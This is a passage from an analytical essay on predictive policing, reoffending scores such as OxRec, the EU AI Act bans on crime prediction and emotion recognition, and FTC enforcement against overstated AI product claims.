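A *place-based forecast* estimates where and when crime is likely, such as a burglary on a particular block during tonight's shift. Sharma describes this as the most common kind of predictive policing. A *person-based score* estimates how likely somebody is to commit a crime or, in some systems, to become the victim of one. A *reoffending score* estimates how likely someone already arrested or convicted is to offend again within a set period, such as two years. Probation services, prisons and courts use these scores more than police forces do.

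The United Kingdom uses reoffending scores heavily. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* (2025) quotes Philip Howard, a data scientist at the ministry, on how his team built its algorithms. The team combined prison and probation records with data from the Police National Computer, then used the same police data to see who had reoffended. This method counts a burglar who is never caught again as someone who stopped offending. The legal scholars Melissa Hamilton and Pamela Ugwudike warn that such data can bring racial bias in policing into the predictions.

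Police records miss more of some crimes than others. Burglary victims have good reason to call the police, but people who buy drugs don't, so drug offences appear in the records mostly where officers look for them. Gaps like this are one reason Raji and colleagues classed many predictive policing tools as attempting tasks that are impossible because the necessary data is lacking.

### The feedback loop

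If police patrol where the software sends them, its forecasts influence the data it learns from next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out the consequences mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), with PredPol in mind. PredPol was the best-known place-based product of the time, and its maker later renamed itself Geolitica.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either finds a crime on 10% of visits. Police used to patrol North more, so the records contain 60 crimes from North and 40 from South.

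1. The software sends patrols in proportion to the records. Of the next 1,000 patrols, 600 go to North and 400 to South.
2. The patrols discover 60 crimes in North and 40 in South.
3. Staff add these to the records, which now contain 120 crimes from North and 80 from South.
4. The software again puts North's share of crime at 60% and sends 600 of the next 1,000 patrols there.

North's true share of crime is 50%, but nothing in this process corrects the error. The software appears accurate because it predicted that 60% of crime would be in North, and police found 60% there.

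Now suppose North has slightly more crime, so patrols discover a crime on 11% of visits to North and 10% of visits to South. North's correct share is 11/21, or about 52%. But the first 1,000 patrols find 66 crimes in North and 40 in South, which raises North's share of the records from 60% to 61%. The next 1,000 raise it to 62%. Ensign and colleagues prove that the software would eventually send every patrol to North.

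With rates this close and software that never discards old records, North's share would reach 90% only after about 200 billion patrols. The process is much faster when crime rates differ more and old records expire. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues let 1% of records expire each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the model was sending all patrols to one area, whose correct share was 57%.

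Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally in the second example, and residents report crime at its true rate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives North a long-run share of 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. The loop is therefore a more serious objection to forecasts of drug offences than to forecasts of burglary. It may still matter for burglary, because reporting rates vary by area and PredPol remained prone to the loop in simulations that included many reported crimes.

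Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting for this by discarding a larger share of the crimes discovered in the district that gets more patrols. When 60% of patrols go to North, the software would keep 40% of the crimes discovered there and 60% of those discovered in South. In the first example, that leaves 24 from each, which is the right ratio. The correction assumes that officers are equally likely to notice a crime in either district. If they stop and search more people in North, the records will still exaggerate North's share.

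### Are the forecasts correct?

A police chief who asks whether such software works may want to know whether its forecasts are correct, whether using it reduces crime, or whether it treats people fairly. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the first example, the forecasts match the records perfectly, yet North gets 50% more patrols than South even though it has no more crime.

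Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested forecasts by a method that PredPol also used. It borrows from earthquake prediction and treats each crime as raising the risk of "aftershocks" in the same place. The expected rate of crime in a box *n* on the map at time *t* is

λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

where μₙ is the box's long-term rate and the sum covers past crimes there, at times *t*ᵢ. Each past crime adds a temporary increase. θ determines its size, and ω how quickly it fades.

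In one Los Angeles police division, the software and a human crime analyst each chose 20 boxes, 150 metres square, for every 12-hour shift. The software's boxes contained 4.7% of the division's burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles when officers were not patrolling them. The analyst's boxes contained 2.1% under the same condition, and random boxes would have contained 1.0%. In two divisions in Kent, England, the software predicted 1.4 and 1.7 times as many crimes as an analyst did.

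The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, published a much less favorable result in 2023. Its reporters Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu checked 23,631 predictions that Geolitica's software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

These results are closer than they look, because Mohler and colleagues counted the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes, whereas The Markup counted the share of predictions that came true. In Los Angeles, 46 crimes fell inside the software's boxes over 117 days. The software drew 40 boxes a day, or about 4,680 in total, so by The Markup's measure it was right about 1% of the time. Random boxes would have been right about 0.2% of the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise the software as twice as good as an expert even though about 99% of its predictions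 were wrong.

The Plainfield figure alone doesn't show that the software was useless, because random predictions might have done even worse. But it does show that an officer who treats the people in a marked box as likely burglars will almost always be mistaken.

### Does crime fall?

The Los Angeles trial also tested whether the patrols reduced crime. On 510 days across three divisions, officers received either the software's boxes or the analyst's at random, without knowing which. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the software's boxes reduced crime by 7.4%, while patrols using the analyst's had no significant effect. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a catalogue of policing research, rates the trial as very rigorous and the method as effective.

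But the 7.4% compares average patrolling in the software's boxes with an estimate for no patrolling there, not the software with the analyst. The estimate comes from days when officers spent more time in the boxes, and that time was not randomly assigned. Officers went there when they had time to spare, and they probably had less of it on days with a lot of crime. Some of the apparent effect could therefore be low crime leading to more patrolling.

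For every 1,000 minutes of patrol, Mohler and colleagues estimate 0.98 fewer crimes with the software's boxes and 0.47 fewer with the analyst's. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.51 ± 1.96 × √(0.43² + 0.51²) ≈ 0.51 ± 1.31

so the trial does not establish that the software's patrols prevented more crime than the analyst's. In the Foothill division, the police recorded 346 of the targeted crimes on the 62 days with the software's boxes and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its advisory board, as the paper discloses.

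An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, had no such ties to a vendor. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) describes how three randomly chosen police districts used a statistical model to identify small squares with a high chance of property crime in the coming month. Three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups could pay officers overtime for special patrols. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with the model.

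With only six districts, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The police held none of the planned monthly strategy meetings, and the hours officers devoted to the programme fell by more than 60%. In the first four months, when effort was high, property crime in two of the districts fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. That improvement didn't last, and RAND could not tell what had caused it. Officers in those two districts had also worked under closer supervision and had questioned residents near recent crimes, which they could have done with an ordinary map.

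In 2013 Chicago police listed people instead of places, identifying 426 as being at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. Local commanders were supposed to intervene before anyone was hurt. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) of RAND found that people on the list were neither more nor less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list may have identified people who were more dangerous, or detectives may have looked at it first when they needed a suspect. Arrest records don't show which explanation is right, and the second would be a serious injustice to anyone wrongly listed.

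These trials tested software and police practices from more than a decade ago. Los Angeles, New York and Chicago have since dropped some of their systems, according to Sharma, and Oakland and Santa Cruz have banned predictive policing.

### OxRec

Dutch probation officers, who advise courts and prosecutors on suspects and offenders, were still using a reoffending score called OxRec at the start of 2026. Researchers at Oxford University developed OxRec, which uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate a person's chance of reoffending within two years and label them low, medium or high risk. Officers used it about 43,500 times a year. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026) reported that the software had never calculated the scores correctly.

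The probation service's OxRec software had contained two errors since the service introduced the tool in 2018. It swapped the formula for prisoners with the formula for everybody else, and it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. The service also ran the tool as if nobody had a severe mental illness, which lowered the scores of people who did.

The Inspectorate simulated the possible combinations of answers to measure the effect of the faults. For reoffending of any kind, the faults changed the risk category in about 21% of cases, making it too low in 14% and too high in 7%. For violent reoffending, they changed it in about 6%. The figures for real offenders may differ, since some combinations of answers are more common than others. The simulated figures also cover only errors in OxRec's calculations, and a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about the person.

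Even without the errors, OxRec was a weak predictor of reoffending. Its developers set its weights using data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch service also applied it to suspects and to offenders who had not gone to prison. When a Dutch validation study paired a person who reoffended with one who did not, OxRec gave the reoffender the higher score 68% of the time, compared with 75% in Sweden.

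The errors in OxRec lasted for seven years even though its formulas and validation study were both public. If a regulator had asked the probation service to demonstrate the tool's capability, the service could have submitted that study, which was genuine but described the published formula rather than what the office computers were calculating. A rule that requires demonstrated capability therefore has to require tests of the installed software, repeated after every change.

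OxRec also used neighbourhood and income, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers likely proxies for race or nationality. Law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The service replied that this score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average, but such a small effect is also a good argument for removing the score. The Inspectorate found that the service had taken no steps since then to measure or prevent discrimination.

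The Inspectorate told the service's directors about its first findings in July 2025, but the service did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026. The Dutch justice ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen explained that staff first needed new working arrangements to keep the quality of their advice from falling. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the probation service could not rule out that the errors had led to early releases or longer sentences, though it thought this very unlikely.

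### What Article 5(1)(d) bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans AI systems that estimate how likely somebody is to commit a crime, if the estimate rests "solely" on profiling or an assessment of their personality. *Profiling* means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police software that predicts terrorism or rioting from facial features alone. The ban reflects the principle that authorities should judge people by what they have done, which is close to the presumption of innocence.

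Like the ban on emotion recognition at work, the ban on predictive policing does not depend on a system's accuracy, so an inaccurate system can fall outside it if its users also consider other evidence.

The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. Such a system is high-risk instead of banned. According to a later post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series, the European Commission's guidelines require anything considered besides profiling and personality to be real, substantial and meaningful. An officer's sign-off on a score would not be enough by itself.

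The Inspectorate thought OxRec looked at first sight like a banned system, but classed it as high-risk because the probation officer's final assessment did not rest solely on profiling. Officers could reject the score if they gave reasons, and their judgement matched it in 78% of cases. That figure alone does not show that they deferred to the software, since two sound assessments would often agree. But a training podcast had told them their own judgement was no more reliable than a coin toss, and some of the five officers the Inspectorate interviewed said the score meant they had to think less. If officers had just copied the scores, the same software might have been illegal. To apply the ban, an authority has to find out how people use a system as well as what it is for.

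The exemption allows a fairly broad range of facts to count. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a page of official examples, treats a score for young suspects in police custody as high-risk rather than banned, because their detention links them to a crime. But an arrest is weaker evidence than a conviction and can depend on where officers patrol.

The Act also covers only AI. The probation service argued that OxRec was not AI because it did not keep learning, but the Inspectorate pointed out that the legal definition doesn't require this. Most of the high-risk requirements will bind the service only from August 2030, because OxRec was already in use. The Inspectorate accepted, however, that three other tools, which predict reoffending by male sex offenders, fall outside the Act because people wrote their scoring rules by hand, even though much the same is claimed for them as for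 OxRec. The service had no evidence that anyone had validated two of the three in the Netherlands.

The ban doesn't cover place-based forecasts because it concerns risk assessments of individual people. According to the AI Act Service Desk, a forecast of burglary in a neighbourhood also isn't on the high-risk list, so long as it isn't linked to identifiable people. This distinction has some logic, since such forecasts don't identify anyone as a suspect. But it means the fewest duties apply to the tools most exposed to the feedback loop, and residents of a marked area still experience the extra patrols.

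A map can also be based on information about individuals. In the Kent trial, the human analyst chose boxes mainly by where known offenders and their associates lived and worked. Software that copied this approach would show officers only boxes on a map, but it might still count as high-risk, because the official examples exclude neighbourhood scores only where they involve no profiling of individuals. An authority would have to inspect the software's inputs to find out.

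### Proof as a condition of funding

In early 2024, Sharma recounts, a group of Democratic senators and representatives wrote to the US Justice Department asking it to stop funding predictive policing unless the technology "is proven not to discriminate and meets standards for effectiveness and accuracy". The condition would apply to any system intended for predictive policing, but funding would depend on what the system had been shown to do. Unlike Article 5(1)(d), the condition would cover maps as well as scores for individuals, and applicants for funding would have to supply the proof.

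The legislators' three standards correspond to the three meanings of "it works". Based on the 2015 trial, the Los Angeles software would probably meet an accuracy standard that compared it with human analysts. It would be hard to prove that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did, and the trial did not test for discrimination.

A police force could still avoid the condition by buying the software with local money. The condition could also prevent the research needed to satisfy it. The National Institute of Justice, part of the Justice Department, paid for the Shreveport experiment before anyone knew whether the model worked. An exemption for controlled trials would solve that problem.

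Deciding what counts as proof is a harder problem. The Justice Department's research guide, CrimeSolutions, describes the 7.4% fall in Los Angeles as a statistically significant difference between patrols guided by the software and those guided by analysts. The trial did not show this, but a vendor applying for federal money could cite the department's website as evidence that it did.

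## Objections that would stand even if the system worked

Proof that a system works answers only the objections that depend on its errors. Critics can find the others by supposing that an emotion reader, lie detector or crime predictor never makes a mistake and asking what would still be wrong with using it. Prégent (2026), a philosopher at Leiden University, does this for emotion recognition in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*. The paper imagines software that is beyond any existing product and combines many signals, adjusts for individuals and cultures, and reliably infers what people feel as they feel it.

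### The surgeon's private distress

In Prégent's doctoral thesis, *Emotional privacy* (2026), a senior surgeon going through a bitter custody dispute arrives at work glad to have operations to concentrate on. The hospital's emotion monitor displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" in front of nurses and doctors. It temporarily blocks her from signing orders for surgery, and a coordinator books her a debrief. The monitor's reading of her feelings is accurate, but she now has to discuss her family life with her employer, and colleagues who trusted her calm begin to think it is an act.

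Prégent's argument has three premises:

1. People need some control over how much others can see of their feelings. They use it to keep their roles apart, and to apologise, reassure or be polite when their feelings are mixed.
2. A reliable emotion reader removes that control, because it reports the feeling whatever expression the person puts on.
3. These practices are valuable enough that nobody should remove the control without a strong justification.

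If the premises are right, greater accuracy makes the harm worse. Prégent calls the interest at stake emotional privacy. It is related to *mental privacy*, people's interest in keeping their thoughts and feelings to themselves, but puts more weight on how hiding feelings benefits social life. In another of her scenarios, a minister apologises on television after a teenager's killing, and viewers' phones score the apology "remorse (10%)". Commentators then discuss the score instead of the minister's words. Prégent points out in Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) that police officers, doctors and politicians can't relive their emotions each time they address the public. Their apologies can still acknowledge what happened and explain what comes next.

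People have adapted to other losses of privacy and might adapt to this one, but Prégent doubts that new customs could replace what was lost. Someone can now forgive a friend while still resentful and let the resentment fade later, which would be difficult if the friend's phone reported the resentment.

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg raises a harder objection, which he has applied to security cameras and brain-reading devices. People read each other's faces all day without violating anyone's privacy, so it is unclear why a machine that does the same thing better would violate it. Prégent replies that the machine's reading is systematic and one-sided, unlike human guesses, which are partial and open to correction. Enough small improvements can turn one practice into another, as when mobile phones became pocket computers. But she assumes, as part of her definition, that a perfect emotion reader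 has already passed that point. Her example of Alfred suggests that much depends on who sees the result. Alfred wears sensors to manage his stress, and at dinner his phone shows an "arousal spike (87%)" while a friend's spouse is speaking, and two guests see it. Prégent suggests a redesign that gives Alfred the feedback privately, which would prevent most of the harm without making the software less accurate.

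Marie's hospital could give a better reply: patients' safety matters more than a surgeon's privacy. But the evidence on stress and surgery is mixed. *New study finds that surgeons under stress make more mistakes* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports up to 66% more mistakes during stressful moments, while *Increased Surgeon Stress Linked to Reduced Surgical Complications* (Gotkine, 2025) describes a study of 793 procedures in which more stress at the start was associated with fewer major complications. The two studies measured different things, and neither shows how a custody dispute affects an operation. A system that read emotions perfectly could therefore still be bad at identifying who is fit to operate.

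Even if a system did predict surgical errors, Prégent would want the hospital to use a confidential check unless the hospital could show that only a visible one would keep patients safe. That seems right, because a short test of attention and steadiness might protect patients just as well without revealing anything about Marie's divorce.

### Workers and pupils who cannot refuse

Marie had formally consented to the monitoring, but consent means little when someone could lose their job for refusing. EPIC (2024), a US privacy research centre, makes the same point about pupils, who can rarely change schools to avoid a system. The argument from unequal power is that employers and schools already control things workers and pupils need, and gain more power by knowing how they feel, especially when that knowledge is accurate. Kupiec therefore argues in *Teaching without emotions* that even the most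 accurate system would not remove this reason for the EU's ban.

Accurate emotion readings are harder to justify than accurate grades and sales figures, which few people want to ban. Grades and sales measure what pupils and workers are there to do, and people can usually improve them by doing it better. Feelings are much harder to change on demand. An accurate emotion reader might help some workers, such as one whose manager wrongly complains of a bad attitude, but it could hurt others. Prégent mentions Mr Smile, a system in Japanese supermarkets that assesses the length and sincerity of employees' smiles. A perfect version could penalise a cashier who was friendly to every customer but didn't feel like smiling.

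The argument does not justify banning every use at work. In Business Reporter's *The ban of the EU's AI Act on emotion AI*, Michel Valstar, who runs the emotion software company BlueSkeye, complains that the ban may block training that helps doctors improve their bedside manner. Kupiec reads the ban as not covering purely educational exercises whose results cannot affect a learner's standing. Applied to workplaces, that reading would answer much of Valstar's complaint, as long as a hospital kept the results out of its doctors' appraisals.

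### A lie detector that is never wrong

Perfect accuracy would remove far more of the case against lie detectors. Mervilus, whom a jury convicted after he failed a polygraph, would have passed a perfect test. Honest suspects and asylum seekers would stand to gain a lot from one. Prégent accepts that reading people's feelings could prevent harm at borders and in law enforcement, and that closer scrutiny may be justified in narrow, high-stakes settings with their own rules of evidence. She also thinks travellers might validly consent to it at an airport checkpoint because, unlike friendship or teaching, a brief security check doesn't depend on an exchange of feelings.

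Even a lie detector that worked could weaken the right to silence. Häuselmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2023) warn in *EU law and emotion data* that processing emotion data during an interrogation may undermine a person's interest in avoiding self-incrimination. If the detector were perfect, every innocent suspect would have a reason to take the test, so a refusal would look like a confession. The right to silence offers little protection if investigators treat silence as proof of guilt.

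Defenders could answer that the right exists largely to protect innocent people from pressure and misleading evidence, which a perfect test would do better. That answer is strong when police ask a suspect about a particular robbery, but weak when an employer asks a worker whether she is pregnant or plans to join a union, because the employer isn't entitled to know. The objection therefore supports limits on who may use the machine and what they may ask, rather than a total ban.

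Even a perfect lie detector would establish only that people believe what they are saying. The robbery victim who identified Mervilus from a distance could have passed as well.

### A crime predictor that is never wrong

The AI Act bans individual crime prediction because, in line with the presumption of innocence, people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour" (Recital 42, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 42 Presumption of innocence in profiling*). Authorities should never judge people on predicted behaviour based solely on profiling or on characteristics such as nationality, debt, number of children or type of car. They also need a reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts, and a human assessment.

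The underlying argument is that the state may punish people only for what they have done. A forecast, even a correct one, is about something they have not done, so it cannot justify punishing them.

"Perfectly accurate" could mean two things. If the software gave correct probabilities, about 70 of every 100 people with a score of 30% would never commit the crime, and nobody could tell in advance which ones. If it predicted crimes with certainty, the police would prevent the crimes they acted on, so nobody could check whether a particular crime would have happened. The person flagged could never prove that they would have changed their mind.

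Critics of the argument can reply that the presumption of innocence is a rule about trials. It requires prosecutors to prove a past crime, and an officer who watches a house has accused nobody. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the European Commission's guidelines cover risk assessments at every stage of law enforcement, from preventing crime to reintegrating offenders. By the last stage a court has already convicted the person, so the presumption cannot explain the whole ban, which must rest mostly on the broader principle about actual behaviour.

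That principle is difficult to apply if a system correctly predicts that a man will kill his wife on Friday. Doing nothing would be indefensible, but the police could warn her, find her somewhere safe to stay and speak to him without treating him as a criminal. It is harder to rule out locking him up until Saturday if the forecast is certain. The argument is therefore very strong against punishment, but weaker against brief measures that protect a likely victim.

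The ban is narrower than the principle. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban covers criminal offences but not administrative ones. An authority may still be able to score people on how likely they are to break administrative rules. The principle concerns how people should "always" be judged, so it would seem to apply there too.

### Which argument to lead with

Campaigners disagree more about which kind of objection to put first than about whether both are sound. In its comments to the Dutch data protection authority, EPIC starts with the science ("Put simply, it doesn't work") and then adds that harms to privacy and autonomy exist whether or not a product is effective. Raji and colleagues also start with systems that don't work. Prégent and Kupiec put more weight on what would be wrong with a system that worked.

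Critics who argue that a system does not work can point to experiments, and legislators can accept their conclusion without first agreeing on the value of privacy. This argument seems to have had some success in Europe. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act banned neither emotion recognition nor individual crime prediction. Legislators later added both bans and justified the one on emotion recognition partly by citing doubts about the science.

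A vendor can answer an objection about accuracy by promising to improve the product. Prégent's thesis cites a warning by the researchers Andrew McStay and Lachlan Urquhart that pressure for accuracy may encourage more invasive sensing. Developers have already moved from faces to heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity, and a platform called Kopernica tracks more than 790 points on the body.

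Arguing that a system would be wrong even if it worked avoids this problem but risks criti-hype, because audiences may forget the "if". Prégent clearly states that no current system is fully functional. She is less careful when she treats market demand for such systems as a compelling reason to think they may soon exist. Police forces have wanted a reliable lie detector for about a century and still do not have one.

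Critics can argue, without conceding anything, that a system doesn't work and that they would object to it even if it did. The first argument is enough to stop an authority from buying a particular product. The case for a permanent ban should start with the second, since the evidence on products may change while the law is in force.

### Reasons and review clauses

Legislators who justify a ban by both a system's unreliability and an imbalance of power leave open what should happen if one reason fails. Prégent calls the case for banning emotion recognition at work "normatively fragile" because she thinks it rests mainly on the technology's current unreliability. That would be a deeper weakness than the ban's exception for medical and safety uses. Kupiec disagrees and considers the imbalance of power the main reason for the ban.

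The wording of Recital 44 partly supports both Kupiec and Prégent. It first gives the scientific shortcomings of emotion recognition as the reason the technology may discriminate and can be intrusive. It then gives that intrusiveness, combined with the imbalance of power, as the reason for the ban. Kupiec is right that power matters in the final step, but Prégent can point out that the intrusiveness seems to come from the bad science.

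The ban would not lapse automatically if the software improved, because Article 5(1)(f) has no accuracy condition. The danger is that courts could read its exceptions more generously or legislators could repeal it. Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of banned practices needs amending. Article 112 doesn't specify which of the reasons in Recital 44 should count for more, so a vendor could cite an impressive trial as grounds for repeal.

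The law could prevent this with one sentence stating that the ban applies however accurate the system is. Vendors would then gain nothing by proving their products accurate. A review would instead examine whether workers had gained a real power to refuse, or whether employers were abusing the exceptions. The ban on crime prediction already comes close to this, since Recital 42 is based on how the state should judge people, not on how well software forecasts crime.

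A ban justified by the weak science behind a technology needs a review clause that specifies what evidence would end it. For police lie detectors, that might be independent field results on statements that investigators later confirmed to be true or false. If the results were good enough, the ban should lapse unless legislators could give another reason for keeping it. They might still forbid certain questions, but they should no longer cite the scientific objection.

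Doubts about the science and concerns about unequal power also justify bans of different breadth. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) criticises the AI Act for expressing serious doubts about the science of emotion recognition and then prohibiting it only in very limited cases. Legislators could answer this criticism by banning emotion recognition at work permanently because of unequal power, and restricting it elsewhere until the science improves. A successful trial would then be a reason to lift the restrictions in shops, but not to let employers monitor how their staff feel.

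## Making those who claim an ability prove it

Instead of banning a product, a legislator can require anyone who claims it has an ability to prove the claim. The claim brings the product under the rule, and the product's performance determines whether the seller has complied. American advertising law applies this approach to almost everything on sale. A company may start selling at once, but it must already have evidence for its claims. American medical device law is stricter about risky products and requires the manufacturer to satisfy a regulator before the first sale.

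### How deception law tests a claim

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and Sayyed (2026), in comments to the agency, agrees with its view that AI products enjoy no exemption. In a deception case over a stress detector, the FTC would have to establish three things:

1. The seller made a claim, expressly or by implication. What counts is how a reasonable buyer would understand it.
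2. The claim was *material*, meaning likely to affect a buyer's decision. The FTC presumes this for express claims, and an employer who pays for a stress detector presumably cares whether it detects stress.
3. The claim was false, or the seller had no *reasonable basis* for it at the time.

Before making a factual claim about a product, a seller must have evidence that provides a reasonable basis for it, called *substantiation*. A seller who writes "clinical trials show" must have the trials. If the seller doesn't cite a specific kind of proof, the FTC considers several factors when judging whether the evidence is enough, including the claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefit to buyers if it is true, the cost of producing evidence, and what experts in the field would expect.

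The FTC can therefore win without proving that a product fails. It can ask what evidence the vendor had when it published the claim, and blaming the tester's microphone doesn't answer that question.

### Four companies and their evidence

Workado sold software that it said could tell AI-written text from human writing with over 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model suited only academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. The model was right about 53% of the time on AI-generated text that was not academic. According to the complaint, quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, Workado had not built the model and had never tested it on the kind of text its customers used.

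Truth in Advertising calls the result "a hair better than a coin toss", which isn't quite right if the figure covers only AI-written text. A detector that caught 53% of such text and never flagged human writing would be far more useful than a coin toss, though it still would not be 98% accurate.

Testing the claim would have taken little work. 149 correct answers in a row, on texts typical of what customers submit, would have supported it with 95% confidence, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05. A test with a few mistakes would have needed more texts, but still not many.

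Under the final order, Workado may advertise the effectiveness of its detectors only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. This usefully adds to the usual duty to keep records, because customers and competitors can then see whether the testing matches how the product is used.

By 2024, Evolv's AI weapon scanners were in more than 800 American schools. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. Officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Like a polygraph, a scanner can be set to miss very little or to raise few false alarms. Evolv's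 first two promises might each have been roughly true at some setting, but a school can use only one setting at a time.

The settlement forbids Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners can do and lets some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", PYMNTS reported. That was a fair description, because the FTC had challenged the advertising and schools could keep using the scanners.

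IntelliVision claimed that its face recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias", was among the most accurate on the market, and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had trained it on images of about 100,000 people and on variants generated from those images. According to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, the agency could cite accuracy tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which IntelliVision's software was not among the 100 best performers.

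The claim about bias was harder to test because "bias" has several meanings. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, wrote in a separate statement that because IntelliVision had not explained the word, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. One interpretation is that the software makes each kind of error equally often for every group, but the software did not. This approach gives sellers a reason to be precise. A vendor who advertises "stress detection" without explaining it would need evidence that the software detects the stress agents feel as well as the stress listeners hear.

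DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had neither tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check its work. The final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000. The FTC did not have to compare the chatbot with lawyers itself, because the company had made the claim and had nothing to support it.

All four companies settled, so no court has ruled on how much evidence an AI claim needs. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards are still developing and will probably require information about a model's training as well as its testing. A careful seller can't yet be sure its test will satisfy the FTC.

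### Misuse of a working tool

The FTC has also decided what deception law does not cover. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. In 2024 the agency alleged that the tool gave users the means to deceive shoppers, and Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering a review-writing service. In December 2025 a new FTC majority set the order aside.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that a company can be liable for supplying the means of deception if it supplies deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. The complaint against Rytr had alleged none of these. The order quotes Ferguson's objection that the complaint's theory would also condemn makers of pencils and paper.

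The decision seems right on the complaint as written, since the FTC had not alleged that anyone published a fake review. But the complaint mentioned users who generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, and few people have bought that many products. A law could require Rytr to investigate such accounts, much as the EU's nudification ban requires some providers to correct misuse. That rule would cover what the tool can do and how people use it, rather than what Rytr said.

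DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes the result as a dual approach in which the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about what they can do. For the call-centre stress detector, enforcement against false claims is the more useful part.

### Enforcement in 2026

The purest example of a pseudo-capability came in May 2026, in an FTC case against Cox Media Group and two smaller firms. They had sold advertisers a service called "Active Listening", which they said used AI to pick up relevant conversations from people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service listened to nobody and that the firms instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. In August the FTC finalized orders requiring the three firms to pay $930,000 in total.

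The agency added that if the service had worked, collecting people's voice data without proper consent would itself have broken the law. Requiring companies to substantiate their claims can protect customers from buying a fake service like Active Listening, but it does nothing for the people whose voices a working version would collect. A company that proved its software could eavesdrop would be advertising it truthfully, but the product would still be illegal.

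In a more contentious policy statement, proposed in July 2026, the FTC argues that companies present their AI systems as aiming for the best possible answers, so buyers expect truthful output. A company may deceive users if it understates how often errors occur or secretly designs the system to pursue some other goal, though a wrong answer alone isn't deceptive. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* objects that the statement treats general marketing language as an implied promise that a chatbot will not lean politically left.

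The objection has some force. If "distilling all of human knowledge" implies a promise of political neutrality, it could imply almost any promise, and the agency could choose which ones to enforce. Ferguson's reading of "zero bias" was safer because IntelliVision had at least used the word "bias".

The FTC is also investigating frontier developers. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that in October the agency demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

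### Claims made to investors

Investors rely on claims about AI too. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began bringing cases over such claims in 2024 under existing anti-fraud rules. One of the first concerned Delphia, an investment adviser that said it fed clients' data, such as their spending and social media activity, into AI that could predict which companies would do well. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. The company paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

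Securities law gives shareholders a reason to check AI claims, and Fleischaker reports that investors filed several class actions over such claims in 2026. Disclosures made under securities law can also give other regulators evidence. A provider whose terms of use exclude recruitment may tell investors how much it earns from recruiters, and an EU authority deciding the system's intended purpose should read both the terms and the investor disclosures.

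### What deception law misses

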